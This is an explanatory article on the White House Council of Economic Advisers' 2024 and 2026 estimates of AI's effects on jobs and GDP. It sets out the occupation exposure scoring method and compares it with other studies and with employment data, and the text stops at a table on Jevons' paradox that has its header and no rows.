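# White House Council of Economic Advisers estimates of AI's economic effects

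## The Council of Economic Advisers and its reports on AI

The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) is the White House office that advises the president on economic policy. Since 2024 it has published estimates of artificial intelligence's possible effects on American jobs and on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year. In March 2024, under President Joe Biden, the CEA estimated in *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence* that 20 percent of workers were in occupations highly exposed to AI, and that half of those workers were in jobs AI might more easily take over. In April 2026, under President Donald Trump, the CEA published *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, which collected outside forecasts that AI would raise GDP by between 1 percent and more than 45 percent, and added the CEA's own figure for AI investment.

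The CEA calculated the 2024 shares by scoring occupations and took the 2026 range from studies by others. It did not use a model of the whole economy for either headline figure.

### Who writes the reports

The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) consists of a chair and two members. The president appoints all three, and the Senate confirms the chair. They have a small staff, whose senior economists have "primary responsibility" for the analysis and the reports, according to the CEA's recruitment page. These economists hold doctorates, and most are on leave for one academic year from a university, a government agency or a research organization. So probably few of the economists behind the 2024 estimates were still there in 2026. One who remained was Steven Braun, the CEA's director of macroeconomic forecasting since 1996.

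The CEA's main publication is the annual Economic Report of the President, which combines a short report by the president with a much longer one by the CEA. It goes to Congress within ten days of the president's budget, according to the Government Publishing Office's catalogue entry, *Economic Report Of The President 2026* (2026), which lists the chair as the author. Jared Bernstein was chair in March 2024, and Pierre Yared of Columbia Business School was acting chair when the 2026 report came out.

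The CEA's estimates differ in kind from those of the Congressional Budget Office, which works for Congress, has no president's program to promote and recommends no policies. The CEA's recruitment page promises the president "objective economic analysis and advice", and its economists may well deliver it. But according to the same page, senior economists take an active part in making policy, and junior economists check the accuracy of both CEA reports and presidential speeches. The Council of Economic Advisers (2026) introduced its 2026 report by saying that each chapter covers "one of the Administration's policy priorities". Deseret News (2026) described the report as focused on trade and tax policies that Trump was trying to highlight amid growing discontent with the economy.

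The chair also has to defend the president's policies in public. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, Trump's nominee for chair, Christopher Phelan, declined to directly answer senators' questions about recent inflation data and the effect of tariffs on consumers (Volkova, 2026, *CEA nominee pressed on inflation, tariffs during Senate hearing*).

The CEA's chapters on AI also promote the sitting president's policies. The 2026 chapter repeats the CEA's own estimates that Trump's 2025 tax law will raise annual GDP growth by more than 1 percent for four years, that deregulation will add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage point a year for two decades, and that the administration's energy policies could lift GDP by 0.3 to 1.2 percent by 2035. An independent forecaster could conceivably reach the same numbers but would have little reason to put them in a chapter on AI. The 2024 chapter includes a passage on Biden's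 "record investments" in apprenticeships.

This is a reason to examine which question the CEA picked, which outside studies it listed, and which of them it called too low, but it is not evidence that anyone manipulated the numbers. Readers can check much of this because the 2026 forecasts come from named studies, and in 2024 the CEA published a second report largely so that outsiders could assess its method.

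### The documents, in order

Five CEA publications deal mainly with AI.

- In March 2024, in chapter 7 of that year's Economic Report, the CEA estimated what share of workers hold jobs highly exposed to AI, and which of those jobs AI might take over.
- In July 2024 came the companion report, the CEA's *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with the same estimates broken down further and compared with employment trends and with other researchers' scores.
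- On January 14, 2025, six days before Biden left office, the CEA's *AI Talent Report* counted the graduates whom American universities train in fields relevant to AI.
- In January 2026, the CEA's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) gathered outside forecasts of AI's effect on GDP and added the CEA's calculation for AI investment.
- In April 2026, the CEA reprinted most of that paper, much of it nearly word for word, as chapter 5 of the new Economic Report.

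Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, set a government-wide policy on AI, and the CEA cites it as the source of its assignment to study the labor market. Both labor reports were already out when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The CEA has made little use of them since. Its 2026 chapter discusses AI and employment entirely through outside research and never mentions the CEA's own occupation scores.

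Unlike the other reports, the *AI Talent Report* covers the people who build AI, rather than those whose work AI may change. The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) judged 154 of the 2,320 fields of study in the federal database of degrees to be relevant to AI software or hardware. The number of bachelor's degrees in those fields more than doubled between 2010 and 2022. Demand seems to have grown faster. Job postings for AI software work rose by 31.7 percent a year between 2015 and 2022, compared with 8.2 percent for the matching bachelor's degrees, though the CEA warned that postings and degrees are too different to compare directly. Non-citizens earned 59 percent of the relevant doctorates in 2022 by the report's detailed count ("nearly half" in its executive summary). The report contains no estimate of AI's effect on GDP or overall employment.

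The CEA does not appear to have published anything else on AI since the April 2026 chapter. As of mid-November 2026, the White House list of CEA publications has later titles on drug prices, hospital contracts, stablecoins, manufacturing and building permits, but none that mentions AI.

### Sharing the gains, or winning the race

Biden's CEA treated AI as a problem of distribution. In its 2024 chapter, it argued that AI lets society produce more from the same resources, so in principle everyone could end up better off. But it said workers who lose their jobs tend to suffer sizable losses, even in a strong labor market and even though most eventually find new work. The CEA argued that whether the gains reach these workers depends on laws and institutions, and that the government should prepare those institutions early, when decisions about a technology have the most influence on how it develops.

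Much of the chapter therefore covers who is liable when an AI system causes harm, how a few firms might come to dominate the market, and what unions and unemployment insurance can do. The CEA suggested building on an expired program for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. It was less favorable to a special tax on AI, citing research that such a tax can help in the short run but not in the long run. It also cautioned that "a productivity boom is not guaranteed" and that the excitement over generative AI might fade.

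Trump's CEA compared countries instead of workers. The "Great Divergence" in the title of its January report is historians' term for the gap that opened between industrializing nations and the rest during the Industrial Revolution, and the CEA asked whether AI could open a second one. In the 2026 chapter, it wrote that the administration was "laying the groundwork for American AI dominance". It then ranked nations on AI investment, performance and use, with the United States first on most measures. For example, American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China. The CEA presented regulation in 2024 as a way to make AI markets work better, but now presents it mainly as a cost. Of the two executive orders it cites in 2026, one is meant to speed up permits for data centers and the other to reduce state-level barriers.

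The 2026 chapter has a short, hopeful section on jobs. The CEA acknowledged that the evidence is mixed, with one study finding falling employment among young workers in fields such as coding and customer service. It then invoked Jevons' paradox, the observation from 1865 that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it. The paradox applies to labor only if AI makes workers substantially more productive, the savings lower prices, and customers respond by buying so much more that firms need more workers in total. The third condition is the hardest to meet. The CEA offered radiologists as a possible example because experts once expected AI to replace them, yet their employment is now historically high.

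The two administrations' economics are closer than their rhetoric. In both chapters, the CEA cited the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and expected AI's effects to arrive with a delay. It also pointed in both to the many jobs that did not exist in 1940. In the 2024 chapter, it noted that past predictions about technology and work had erred overwhelmingly toward expecting machines to replace people. Without the policy sections, a reader would have some trouble guessing which president each chapter was written for, except that in the 2026 chapter the CEA took for granted that AI would bring "profound economic transformation."

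### The terms the estimates depend on

The GDP forecasts are mostly about levels, but they are easy to misread as forecasts of growth. A level effect is how much larger GDP is by some date than it would otherwise have been, while a growth effect is how much faster GDP grows each year. Suppose two employees have the same salary, and one gets a single extra raise of 5 percent while the other gets an extra half a percentage point every year. After ten years, both are about 5 percent ahead of where they would have been. After thirty years, the first is still 5 percent ahead, but the second is ahead by about 16 percent. The CEA thought in 2024 that the computer and internet boom had probably produced a level effect, because productivity growth eventually fell back to its earlier trend. The range of 1 to 45 percent in the 2026 chapter is also a level effect, an estimate of how much larger the economy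 might be.

Total factor productivity (TFP) measures efficiency and technology through the output produced from given amounts of labor and capital. A bakery that sells more bread because it bought a second oven has added capital, but if the same bakers make more loaves with the same oven by reorganizing their work, TFP has risen. Building an AI data center counts toward GDP immediately as investment, while AI raises TFP only if businesses later produce more with the same workers and machines. That can take decades. The CEA traced many of the productivity gains of the 1990s to technology that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s.

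The CEA reported in 2026 that investment in information-processing equipment and software grew at an annual rate of 28 percent in the first half of 2025. This is an annualized rate, which shows how much investment would grow in a full year if it kept growing at the same pace. The actual rise over those six months was about 13 percent, which compounds to 28 percent over two half-years. The CEA also states its own figure for AI investment and GDP as an annualized rate, without explaining the term.

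The job estimates instead assume that an occupation is a bundle of tasks and that technology takes over tasks one at a time. The CEA gives the example of a school bus driver. If AI one day drives the bus, somebody may still have to keep the children in order and see them on and off safely, so the job could change a great deal but survive.

AI exposure compares those bundles. It measures how important the activities that researchers think suit AI are to an occupation, relative to its other activities. A clerk who spends the day checking forms has a highly exposed job, while a roofer who occasionally fills in a form does not. Workers in an occupation with a high score may gain or lose from AI.

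AI's effect on workers depends on whether it complements them, by making their labor more valuable, or substitutes for them, by doing their work. The personal computer did both to people with similar schooling. After offices adopted it, the pay and number of paralegals rose, while the number of typists and stenographers fell.

Nobody can observe in advance which occupations will decline as typists did, so the CEA used the difficulty of the work as a proxy. It reasoned that replacing a person is cheapest where the AI-exposed activities are simple, and in July 2024 it labeled jobs with high exposure and low difficulty "potentially AI-vulnerable". Axios had already omitted "potentially" that March in the headline *10% of workers are vulnerable to AI, advisers tell Biden* (2024). In its own chapter, the CEA warned that the figure does not mean those workers will inevitably lose their jobs.

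## How the CEA scored occupations for exposure to AI

The CEA built its exposure scores on judgments by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization, about which kinds of work suit AI. Both organizations started from O*NET, the Labor Department's database of what each occupation involves. It covers 41 general work activities, such as "processing information" and "assisting and caring for others". Trained analysts and surveyed workers have rated how important each activity is to every occupation, from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important).

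Pew's analysts used their "collective judgment" to sort the activities by exposure to AI, according to Kochhar's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (2023). When an activity was hard to place, they looked at the detailed tasks within it. "Performing for or working directly with the public" covers 14 such tasks, from dancing and auditioning to answering customers' questions. The analysts thought AI could do or help with most of them, so they rated the activity high. They rated "coaching and developing others" low because it mostly involves personal contact. They labeled 16 activities high, 16 medium and nine low. The CEA kept the high group and combined the other 25 activities, so it treated medium and low exposure the same.

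### From ratings to scores

The Council of Economic Advisers set out its calculation in an appendix to the July 2024 report. It first standardized the ratings. Some activities matter in nearly every job, so a rating of 4 may be nothing special for one activity and remarkable for another. The CEA therefore restated each rating as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for all workers. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average.) Writing z for a standardized rating and Σ for a sum, the exposure score of an occupation is:

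**Exposure = (1/16) × Σ z(importance of each exposed activity) − (1/25) × Σ z(importance of each other activity)**

The second score uses a separate rating of how difficult or complex each activity is in a given job, on a scale of 1 to 7. For "evaluating information to determine compliance with standards", reviewing forms for completeness rates a 1, evaluating a complicated insurance claim a 4, and ruling on a complicated motion in court a 6. The CEA standardized these ratings too and averaged them over the exposed activities only:

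**Performance requirements = (1/16) × Σ z(difficulty of each exposed activity)**

Suppose there were only four activities, two of them exposed. With invented ratings, an office clerk's importance scores might look like this:

| Activity | Exposed? | Clerk's rating | Average rating | Standard deviation | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing information | Yes | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
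| Working with computers | Yes | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| Assisting and caring for others | No | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Handling and moving objects | No | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

The exposed activities average +0.4 and the others −0.3, so the clerk's exposure score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. If the two exposed activities have standardized difficulties of −1.0 and −0.8, the clerk's performance requirements score is −0.9. The CEA's actual scores for billing and posting clerks are close, at 0.71 for exposure and −0.98 for performance requirements.

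Because of the subtraction, a job can involve much AI-exposed work and still score low if its other activities matter even more. Human resources managers have the lowest exposure score of any occupation, −0.67, yet their exposed activities are more difficult than those of 85% of workers.

### Where the 20 and the 10 percent come from

The scores rise smoothly with no natural break, so the CEA had to choose a cutoff. It followed Pew and counted the top quarter of occupations as highly exposed, with each occupation counting once no matter how many people work in it. At that cutoff, exposed activities are about a quarter of a standard deviation more important to a job than the others. Occupations above the cutoff account for 20 percent of workers.

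The 20 percent figure therefore comes mostly from the choice of cutoff. If the CEA had labeled 30 activities as exposed, or only five, a quarter of occupations would still have scored above the cutoff, and they would probably have employed roughly a fifth or a quarter of the workforce. Pew applied the same cutoff to its own version of the scores and got 19 percent.

The 10 percent figure also depends on where the CEA set a cutoff. It set the cutoff for performance requirements at the median, weighted by hours worked, so half of all work falls below it by definition. About half of the highly exposed workers fell below it too. That is roughly the split one would expect if exposure and performance requirements were unrelated, though the CEA found a weak positive correlation of 0.28 between them.

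The cutoffs also separate occupations with nearly identical requirements scores. Eligibility interviewers for government programs are the most exposed occupation, at 0.92, but they do not count as "potentially AI-vulnerable" because their requirements score of 0.06 is just above the median. Commercial and industrial designers do count, with a requirements score of 0.02.

The CEA tested its results by raising the exposure cutoff to the 90th percentile of occupations and lowering it to the 50th. The share of workers above the cutoff necessarily changes a lot, but the pattern across the earnings distribution barely changes, with exposure still highest in the lower-middle part and rising again toward the top. This is good evidence for the comparisons between groups, but not for the headline share of exposed workers. In its March chapter, the CEA acknowledged that its approach "does not tell us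 how widespread these effects will be".

### Who holds the exposed jobs

The CEA matched its scores to full-time, year-round workers in a large 2022 Census Bureau survey. It ranked occupations by average earnings and divided them into ten groups. More than a third of workers in the third and fourth groups from the bottom are highly exposed, followed by more than a quarter in the top two groups. Exposed workers in the lower-paid groups mostly do less difficult work, with low performance requirements, while those in the top groups mostly do more difficult work, with high requirements.

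Overall exposure is a poor guide to vulnerability. Men and women are about equally exposed (19 and 20 percent), but 12 percent of women are in potentially vulnerable jobs, compared with 9 percent of men. College graduates are more exposed than people with only a high school education (21 and 17 percent) but much less likely to be in potentially vulnerable jobs (6 and 14 percent). Asian workers have the highest exposure of any racial or ethnic group, 23 percent, and the lowest vulnerability, 7 percent. After age 25, exposure changes little while vulnerability rises.

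Architects and engineers are the extreme case, with 90 percent of workers in that occupational group highly exposed and only 4 percent vulnerable. Office support and transportation have the highest concentrations of vulnerable workers.

Exposure and vulnerability vary little across the nine Census divisions, with exposure ranging from 18.5 to 20.5 percent and vulnerability from 9.4 to 11.3 percent. At a finer scale, the densest urban areas have the most exposed workers, while vulnerable jobs are somewhat more common in rural areas. The CEA listed the 25 local areas with the highest rates of each, and only the southern part of Manatee County, Florida, appears on both lists. But the link to population density is weak, and the CEA thought density alone would be only modestly useful for finding the workers at risk.

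### Checking the scores against actual jobs

Some of the results look right. Proofreaders have an exposure score of 0.73, and the difficulty of their exposed activities is in the 4th percentile, so they are one of the clearest examples of a vulnerable occupation. Electrical engineers are about as exposed, at 0.75, but the difficulty of their exposed activities is in the top percentile, so the CEA would expect AI to help them more than replace them.

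Some of the difficulty rankings look odd. Judicial law clerks, who research cases and draft opinions for judges, are in the 20th percentile of difficulty, below payroll clerks in the 27th. This is probably because the CEA averages difficulty over all 16 exposed activities, even those a job barely involves. Law clerks don't operate vehicles or control machines, which are two of the 16, and their low ratings on those presumably offset high ratings for analyzing information. The same averaging would raise the scores of pilots and nuclear reactor operators, whose jobs do involve such work.

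The score for writers and authors is the hardest to defend. The CEA scores them at −0.50, among the 25 least exposed occupations, alongside dancers and bartenders. "Thinking creatively" is one of the exposed activities, but the list of 41 activities doesn't include writing, which is what chatbots most obviously do.

Scores based on what people use chatbots for are very different from the CEA's. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2024. It scored occupations by how often, how successfully and how broadly people used Copilot for the activities each job involves. Writers and authors came fifth. Passenger attendants came third and product demonstrators 24th, and both are also on the CEA's list of the 25 least exposed occupations. Here the CEA may be closer to the truth. Attendants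 rank high in the Copilot data because much of their job is giving people information, but a chatbot cannot hand out meals or help passengers off a plane. Proofreaders, who came 19th, score high on both methods.

### Whether the 2023 list still fits

Pew chose the 16 activities in 2023, and the CEA never updated them. Later evidence supports some of the choices. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) checked Pew's labels against conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*. The most common activity, at 15 percent of conversations, was "Thinking creatively", which Pew had rated as highly exposed.

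"Operating vehicles, mechanized devices, or equipment" is also on Pew's list, though it accounted for no conversations. Including it probably explains why transportation has so many vulnerable workers, and why the CEA puts a fifth of logging employment in vulnerable jobs even though logging equipment operators are close to zero in the Copilot data. But chatbot records would never show a self-driving truck, and Kochhar left out robots while counting driving as something AI can do. The CEA meant AI of every kind, so its score combines chatbots and self-driving vehicles, which could arrive in workplaces at very different times.

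The CEA's treatment of 25 activities as not exposed is a more serious problem, because the more important these activities are to a job, the lower the job's score. They include teaching, giving advice, coaching, and interpreting information for others. Tomlinson and colleagues found that Copilot mostly acted as an adviser or teacher. It coached users, an activity Pew had put in its lowest category, about ten times as often as it helped them coach someone else. People were less satisfied when Copilot supported them directly than when it helped them support others, which gives some support to Pew's doubts about personal contact. Still, the CEA would give a low score to a job that consists largely of explaining things, which is hard to justify now.

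AI has also changed. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rated tasks against a current system that can plan, browse the web and work in ordinary office software through the employee's own account. The CEA expected researchers to review its framework as new data came in. A revised list would probably move several activities from the group of 25 to the group of 16, and some occupations near the bottom of the CEA's ranking would move up a long way.

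### How other measures compare

The CEA's scores have a correlation of 0.95 with Pew's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Both are based on the same 16 activities, so the high correlation is expected and doesn't independently confirm either set of scores. Their results still differ in places. For example, Pew found that 3 percent of workers without a high school diploma were highly exposed, while the CEA found 11 percent.

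One reason could be how the ratings were combined. Pew Research Center's methodology for the O*NET analysis uses raw ratings and divides the average for high-exposure activities by the sum of the averages for high-, medium- and low-exposure activities. For mechanical drafters, these averages are 3.28, 2.88 and 2.16, so the share is 3.28 / 8.32, or 0.39. Another reason could be the samples, because Pew included part-time workers and counted only people aged 25 and over in its education figures.

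The CEA also compared its scores with several other measures, found positive correlations with all of them, and concluded that the basic findings were "unlikely to be sensitive to the particular measure used". Later work suggests this conclusion was too confident. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) compared five measures and found that they differ substantially in which occupations they rate as exposed. Some give higher scores to low-paid jobs, while newer ones focused on AI give higher scores to well-paid jobs, with wage correlations of 0.27 to 0.54. The scores in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) are negatively correlated with three indices that predate large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

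The usual benchmark is a set of scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. They asked whether a language model could halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. A task gets full credit if the model could do this alone and half credit if it would need additional software. These predictions have matched actual use fairly well. Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between these scores and their own. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible 97 percent of the tasks it had observed people doing with Claude.

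But people don't yet give AI many of the tasks it could feasibly do. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94 percent of tasks were feasible, while Claude covered 33 percent by Anthropic's "observed exposure" measure, which gives the most weight to automated use at work. Computer programmers ranked highest, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers were at 67 percent. These figures are based on use of Claude, so they miss use of other AI systems. They also depend partly on the earlier predictions. Mouchel and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic's measure counts a task as zero if Eloundou and colleagues rated it infeasible, however often people use Claude for it.

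The headline shares from these studies range from a fifth of workers to four fifths, mainly because each counts something different:

| Measure | Share of workers | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers | 20% | Workers in the quarter of occupations with the highest scores |
| Kochhar | 19% | The same, using Pew's scores |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 80% | Workers for whom AI could affect at least a tenth of their tasks |
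| Eloundou and colleagues | 19% | Workers for whom AI could affect at least half of their tasks |
| Anthropic | 70% | Workers with at least one task for which Claude sees enough use |

Three of these figures are about a fifth, but the similarity is a coincidence rather than agreement. The CEA and Pew fixed the share of occupations in advance, while Eloundou and colleagues fixed the share of tasks and left the number of workers open.

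Tomlinson and colleagues showed that such numbers depend heavily on the threshold for counting an activity. They estimated the share of workers who have at least half of their work in activities for which people use Copilot. That share is about 0 percent if an activity must make up 1 percent of usage to count, and about 100 percent if 0.01 percent is enough. They therefore only ranked occupations and did not publish a headline share, which seems the right decision for this kind of data.

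Mouchel and colleagues found a similar problem in the half credit for tasks that need additional software. Their preferred index counts fewer exposed workers than Eloundou and colleagues did when these tasks get half credit, but more when they get none. They called how much credit to give "a choice that no data can settle", because it depends on how much weight one wants to give to software that does not exist yet.

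### Who gains when AI helps

The CEA's 10 percent also depends on its assumption that AI replaces people in easy work first. The CEA cited evidence that points the other way. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that among call center workers given an AI assistant, the least experienced and least skilled gained the most. The CEA suggested that AI trained on the work of existing employees may be good at bringing novices up to standard but unable to outdo the best of those employees. The economist David Autor has argued more broadly that AI could let middle-class workers do things that only highly paid experts could do before. If this is right, some of the people the CEA labeled as vulnerable could be among those who benefit most.

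The CEA conceded that performance requirements today may not predict who AI will help or harm. It reasoned that if workers do adapt, the difficulty ratings of their jobs should rise, and it looked for such a rise in past data. From 2007 to 2022, the exposed activities became more difficult for the median worker in exposed jobs with high requirements, but their difficulty hardly changed for the median worker in vulnerable jobs. The CEA took this as a sign that the vulnerable jobs were not adapting. But the comparison ends at about the time ChatGPT came out, so it is weak evidence against an argument about what workers could do with such tools.

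The call center study does not refute the CEA either, because it compares people within one job, while the CEA compares jobs. An AI assistant could make every novice better at answering calls and still reduce the number of novices the company needs.

The CEA also acknowledged that costs could work against its assumption. Difficult work is harder to automate, but the people who do it are paid more, so replacing them saves more. Actual use so far gives little sign that AI is used first in low-paid work. In Anthropic's data, the most exposed quarter of workers earn 47 percent more on average than workers with no exposure. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns also found more AI use in better-paid occupations. They associated higher wages with working together with AI, and lower wages with handing tasks over to it. This correlation across occupations cannot show whether AI changed anyone's pay.

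## Testing the scores against employment records

The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) designed its 2024 scores to show whose work AI might change. The scores do not predict how many jobs the economy will have, because O*NET lists tasks people do now and total employment also depends on tasks that nobody does yet. A similar score for typists in 1960 might have correctly predicted the loss of typing jobs, but it could not have predicted the creation of jobs in web design. The CEA cited an estimate that about 60 percent of work is in job titles that did not exist in 1940. For total employment, it relied on history rather than the scores, noting that the share of working-age Americans with jobs was close to its long-term high after centuries of predictions of mass technological unemployment.

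The scores don't predict timing either. Companies have to rebuild their processes around a new technology, and one slow step can hold up all the others. The CEA noted that several researchers expected sizeable productivity gains within the decade and that effects on jobs could come as quickly, but it could not estimate that timing from its scores.

### The CEA's four checks

The CEA looked for early signs of AI's effects in four sets of records. It started with employment growth and found that vulnerable occupations, those with high exposure and low performance requirements, had grown more slowly than the rest for nearly two decades. The gap between them and exposed occupations with high requirements widened in the late 2010s. Most of this happened before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so generative AI cannot have caused it.

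Computers are a more likely cause of the slow growth. The CEA compared its scores with measures that the economists David Autor and David Dorn had used to explain which jobs computers helped and which they replaced. Performance requirements have a correlation of 0.61 with abstract work, which computers tended to help, and exposure has a correlation of 0.29 with routine work, which they tended to replace. The CEA's vulnerable group therefore partly consists of jobs that computers were already tending to replace. If AI continues this pattern, the group may be a good guess about the future, but its slow growth is not evidence about AI.

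To look for more recent effects, the CEA used payroll data to compare each industry's job growth in 2023 with its trend from 2007 to 2019. Industries with more exposed workers mostly had not fallen further behind their trends. The relationship was slightly negative for vulnerable workers, but weaker than the CEA would have expected if AI were already replacing many people. The test was weak because few industries employ mainly exposed workers, and many of those are small. One year was also probably too soon to see an effect, since many firms had not yet reorganized around AI.

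The CEA then used a government survey that interviews the same people a year apart. Workers in 2022 and 2023 were slightly more likely than those in 2015 to 2019 to move into exposed jobs with high requirements, and slightly less likely to move into vulnerable ones, whatever job they started in. People describe their own occupations in this survey, often imprecisely, and earlier research suggests that such errors overstate the share of higher-skilled jobs. A one-year window also misses anyone who goes back to school before changing careers.

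The last check used old O*NET ratings. Between 2007 and 2022, the average difficulty of AI-exposed activities rose by nearly 0.3 standard deviations. About 80 percent of the increase happened within occupations, and the rest came from people working in different occupations than before. The difficulty of other activities rose about as much, so the CEA concluded that work in general had become more demanding and that AI was probably not the reason.

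Requirements hardly rose in the typical vulnerable job, but this is partly a result of the method. The CEA sorted occupations by their ratings at the end of the period and then measured how the ratings had changed. An occupation whose work became much harder was therefore more likely to end up above the median and outside the vulnerable group. Sorting by the 2007 ratings would have been a fairer test. The ratings themselves are also imperfect, because O*NET does not update every occupation each year and people may have come to interpret its scales differently.

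### Young workers

In its 2026 chapter, the Council of Economic Advisers relied on three outside studies and called the evidence on jobs mixed. The most worrying, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms.

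Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in an update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, through June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups using the exposure scores of Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and risen about 10 percent in the other three. The most exposed groups therefore had 89 workers of that age for every 100 in 2022, 19 percent fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had grown as fast as the other groups.

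The newer figure of 19 percent is not directly comparable with the earlier 16 percent, because it does not adjust for firm-level changes. By the newer method, the shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent about a year later. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall.

The age pattern fits poorly with the CEA's 2024 analysis, in which the share of workers in vulnerable jobs rises with age. The CEA had worried that older workers would find it hardest to recover from losing a job, but so far the people struggling seem to be those looking for their first job. An occupation's score cannot capture this because it treats a new employee and a 20-year veteran as doing the same work.

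The CEA's distinction between substitutes and complements matches employment records better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps workers do it. Each standard deviation increase in automated use was associated with about 10 percent lower employment growth among the youngest workers. Use that mostly helped workers had no such link, and was associated with slightly higher growth among workers over 40.

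AI may not have caused the whole shortfall. Exposed occupations employ more college graduates, and adjusting for education shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 to 9 percentage points. This adjustment may remove too much, since AI may be replacing the knowledge that colleges teach. Exposed jobs also boomed during the pandemic. The position of young workers in them, relative to the least exposed jobs, rose about 13 points by mid-2020 and then fell about 30, so about 13 points of the fall only reversed the boom. The remaining 17 are harder to explain that way.

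The third reason seems the most serious. In a large Census Bureau survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP records. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists attributed part of the discrepancy to the Census Bureau's revised population weights. They also reported that their estimates with firm-level adjustments had become more sensitive to the choice of method.

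Government payroll records support the scores. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) compared combinations of industry and state and found that employment of early-career workers in the most exposed fifth of these fell 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Hiring dropped immediately. But some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, and interest rate policy may explain up to a quarter of the decline.

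Other data fit these results less well. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes one study in which unemployment rose less among workers in more exposed occupations, and another in which job postings for exposed occupations were already falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Postings are also volatile. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations at 40 percent in July and 29 percent in September. Entry-level hiring in exposed work has probably weakened, but nobody has shown how much of that is due to AI.

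### The whole labor market

The CEA compared the payroll study with one by Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee, which the Budget Lab at Yale released on October 1, 2025 (Datamation, *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*, 2025). Gimbel and her colleagues tracked the mix of occupations for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the share of people in highly exposed jobs should have fallen and more of the unemployed should have come from those jobs, but neither happened. The mix was changing slightly faster than it did after computers or the internet arrived, but the change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

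The two studies conflict less than the CEA's word "mixed" suggests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread job losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of their sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 21-point gap for those workers comes to at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample, which would be easy to miss in national figures. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the Yale study's researchers conceded that their method could miss a small disruption to jobs, though not a large one.

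The third study had more positive results. In *AI, Output, and Employment*, Johnston and Makridis (2026) used records from nearly all American employers to compare industries across states. An industry's exposure to AI varies by state because its mix of staff does. The oil industry in Texas, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and other workers than the oil industry in Oklahoma. They found that one standard deviation more exposure raised output by 7 percent. Employment rose 4 percent where AI needs human collaboration and did not change significantly where AI can work alone. The CEA's chapter, citing the paper's 2025 version, had instead reported that employment fell where AI can directly replace labor.

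The timing raises doubts about the result, because gains of this size seem too large for how little AI businesses were using. The effects began in 2021, which Makridis and Johnston attributed to early business tools such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Only 4.8 percent of American businesses reported using AI that year, though 44 percent of the very largest did, according to the American Economic Association's *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The study controls for nationwide booms in an industry, but a pandemic boom could still have favored the states where that industry already had more office workers. In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels later used workers' own reports of AI use and found positive but imprecise differences in employment, which they said did not prove that AI was the cause.

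The latest national figures are inconclusive. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But unemployment fell to 4.0 percent, below the 4.4 percent for December 2025 that the CEA had cited as reassurance. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explained that the rate fell because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so a low rate is less reassuring than it was. However, leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, and AI is unlikely to have caused those losses. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI.

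### Jevons' paradox in numbers

The CEA's hopeful argument about jobs in 2026 was that Jevons' paradox could apply to labor. This requires higher productivity, then lower prices, then a large enough rise in demand.

Suppose 100 translators each translate 10 documents a week, and AI raises that by 20 percent, to 12. The number of translators needed then depends on how many more documents customers want:

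| Rise in demand | Documents per week | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|
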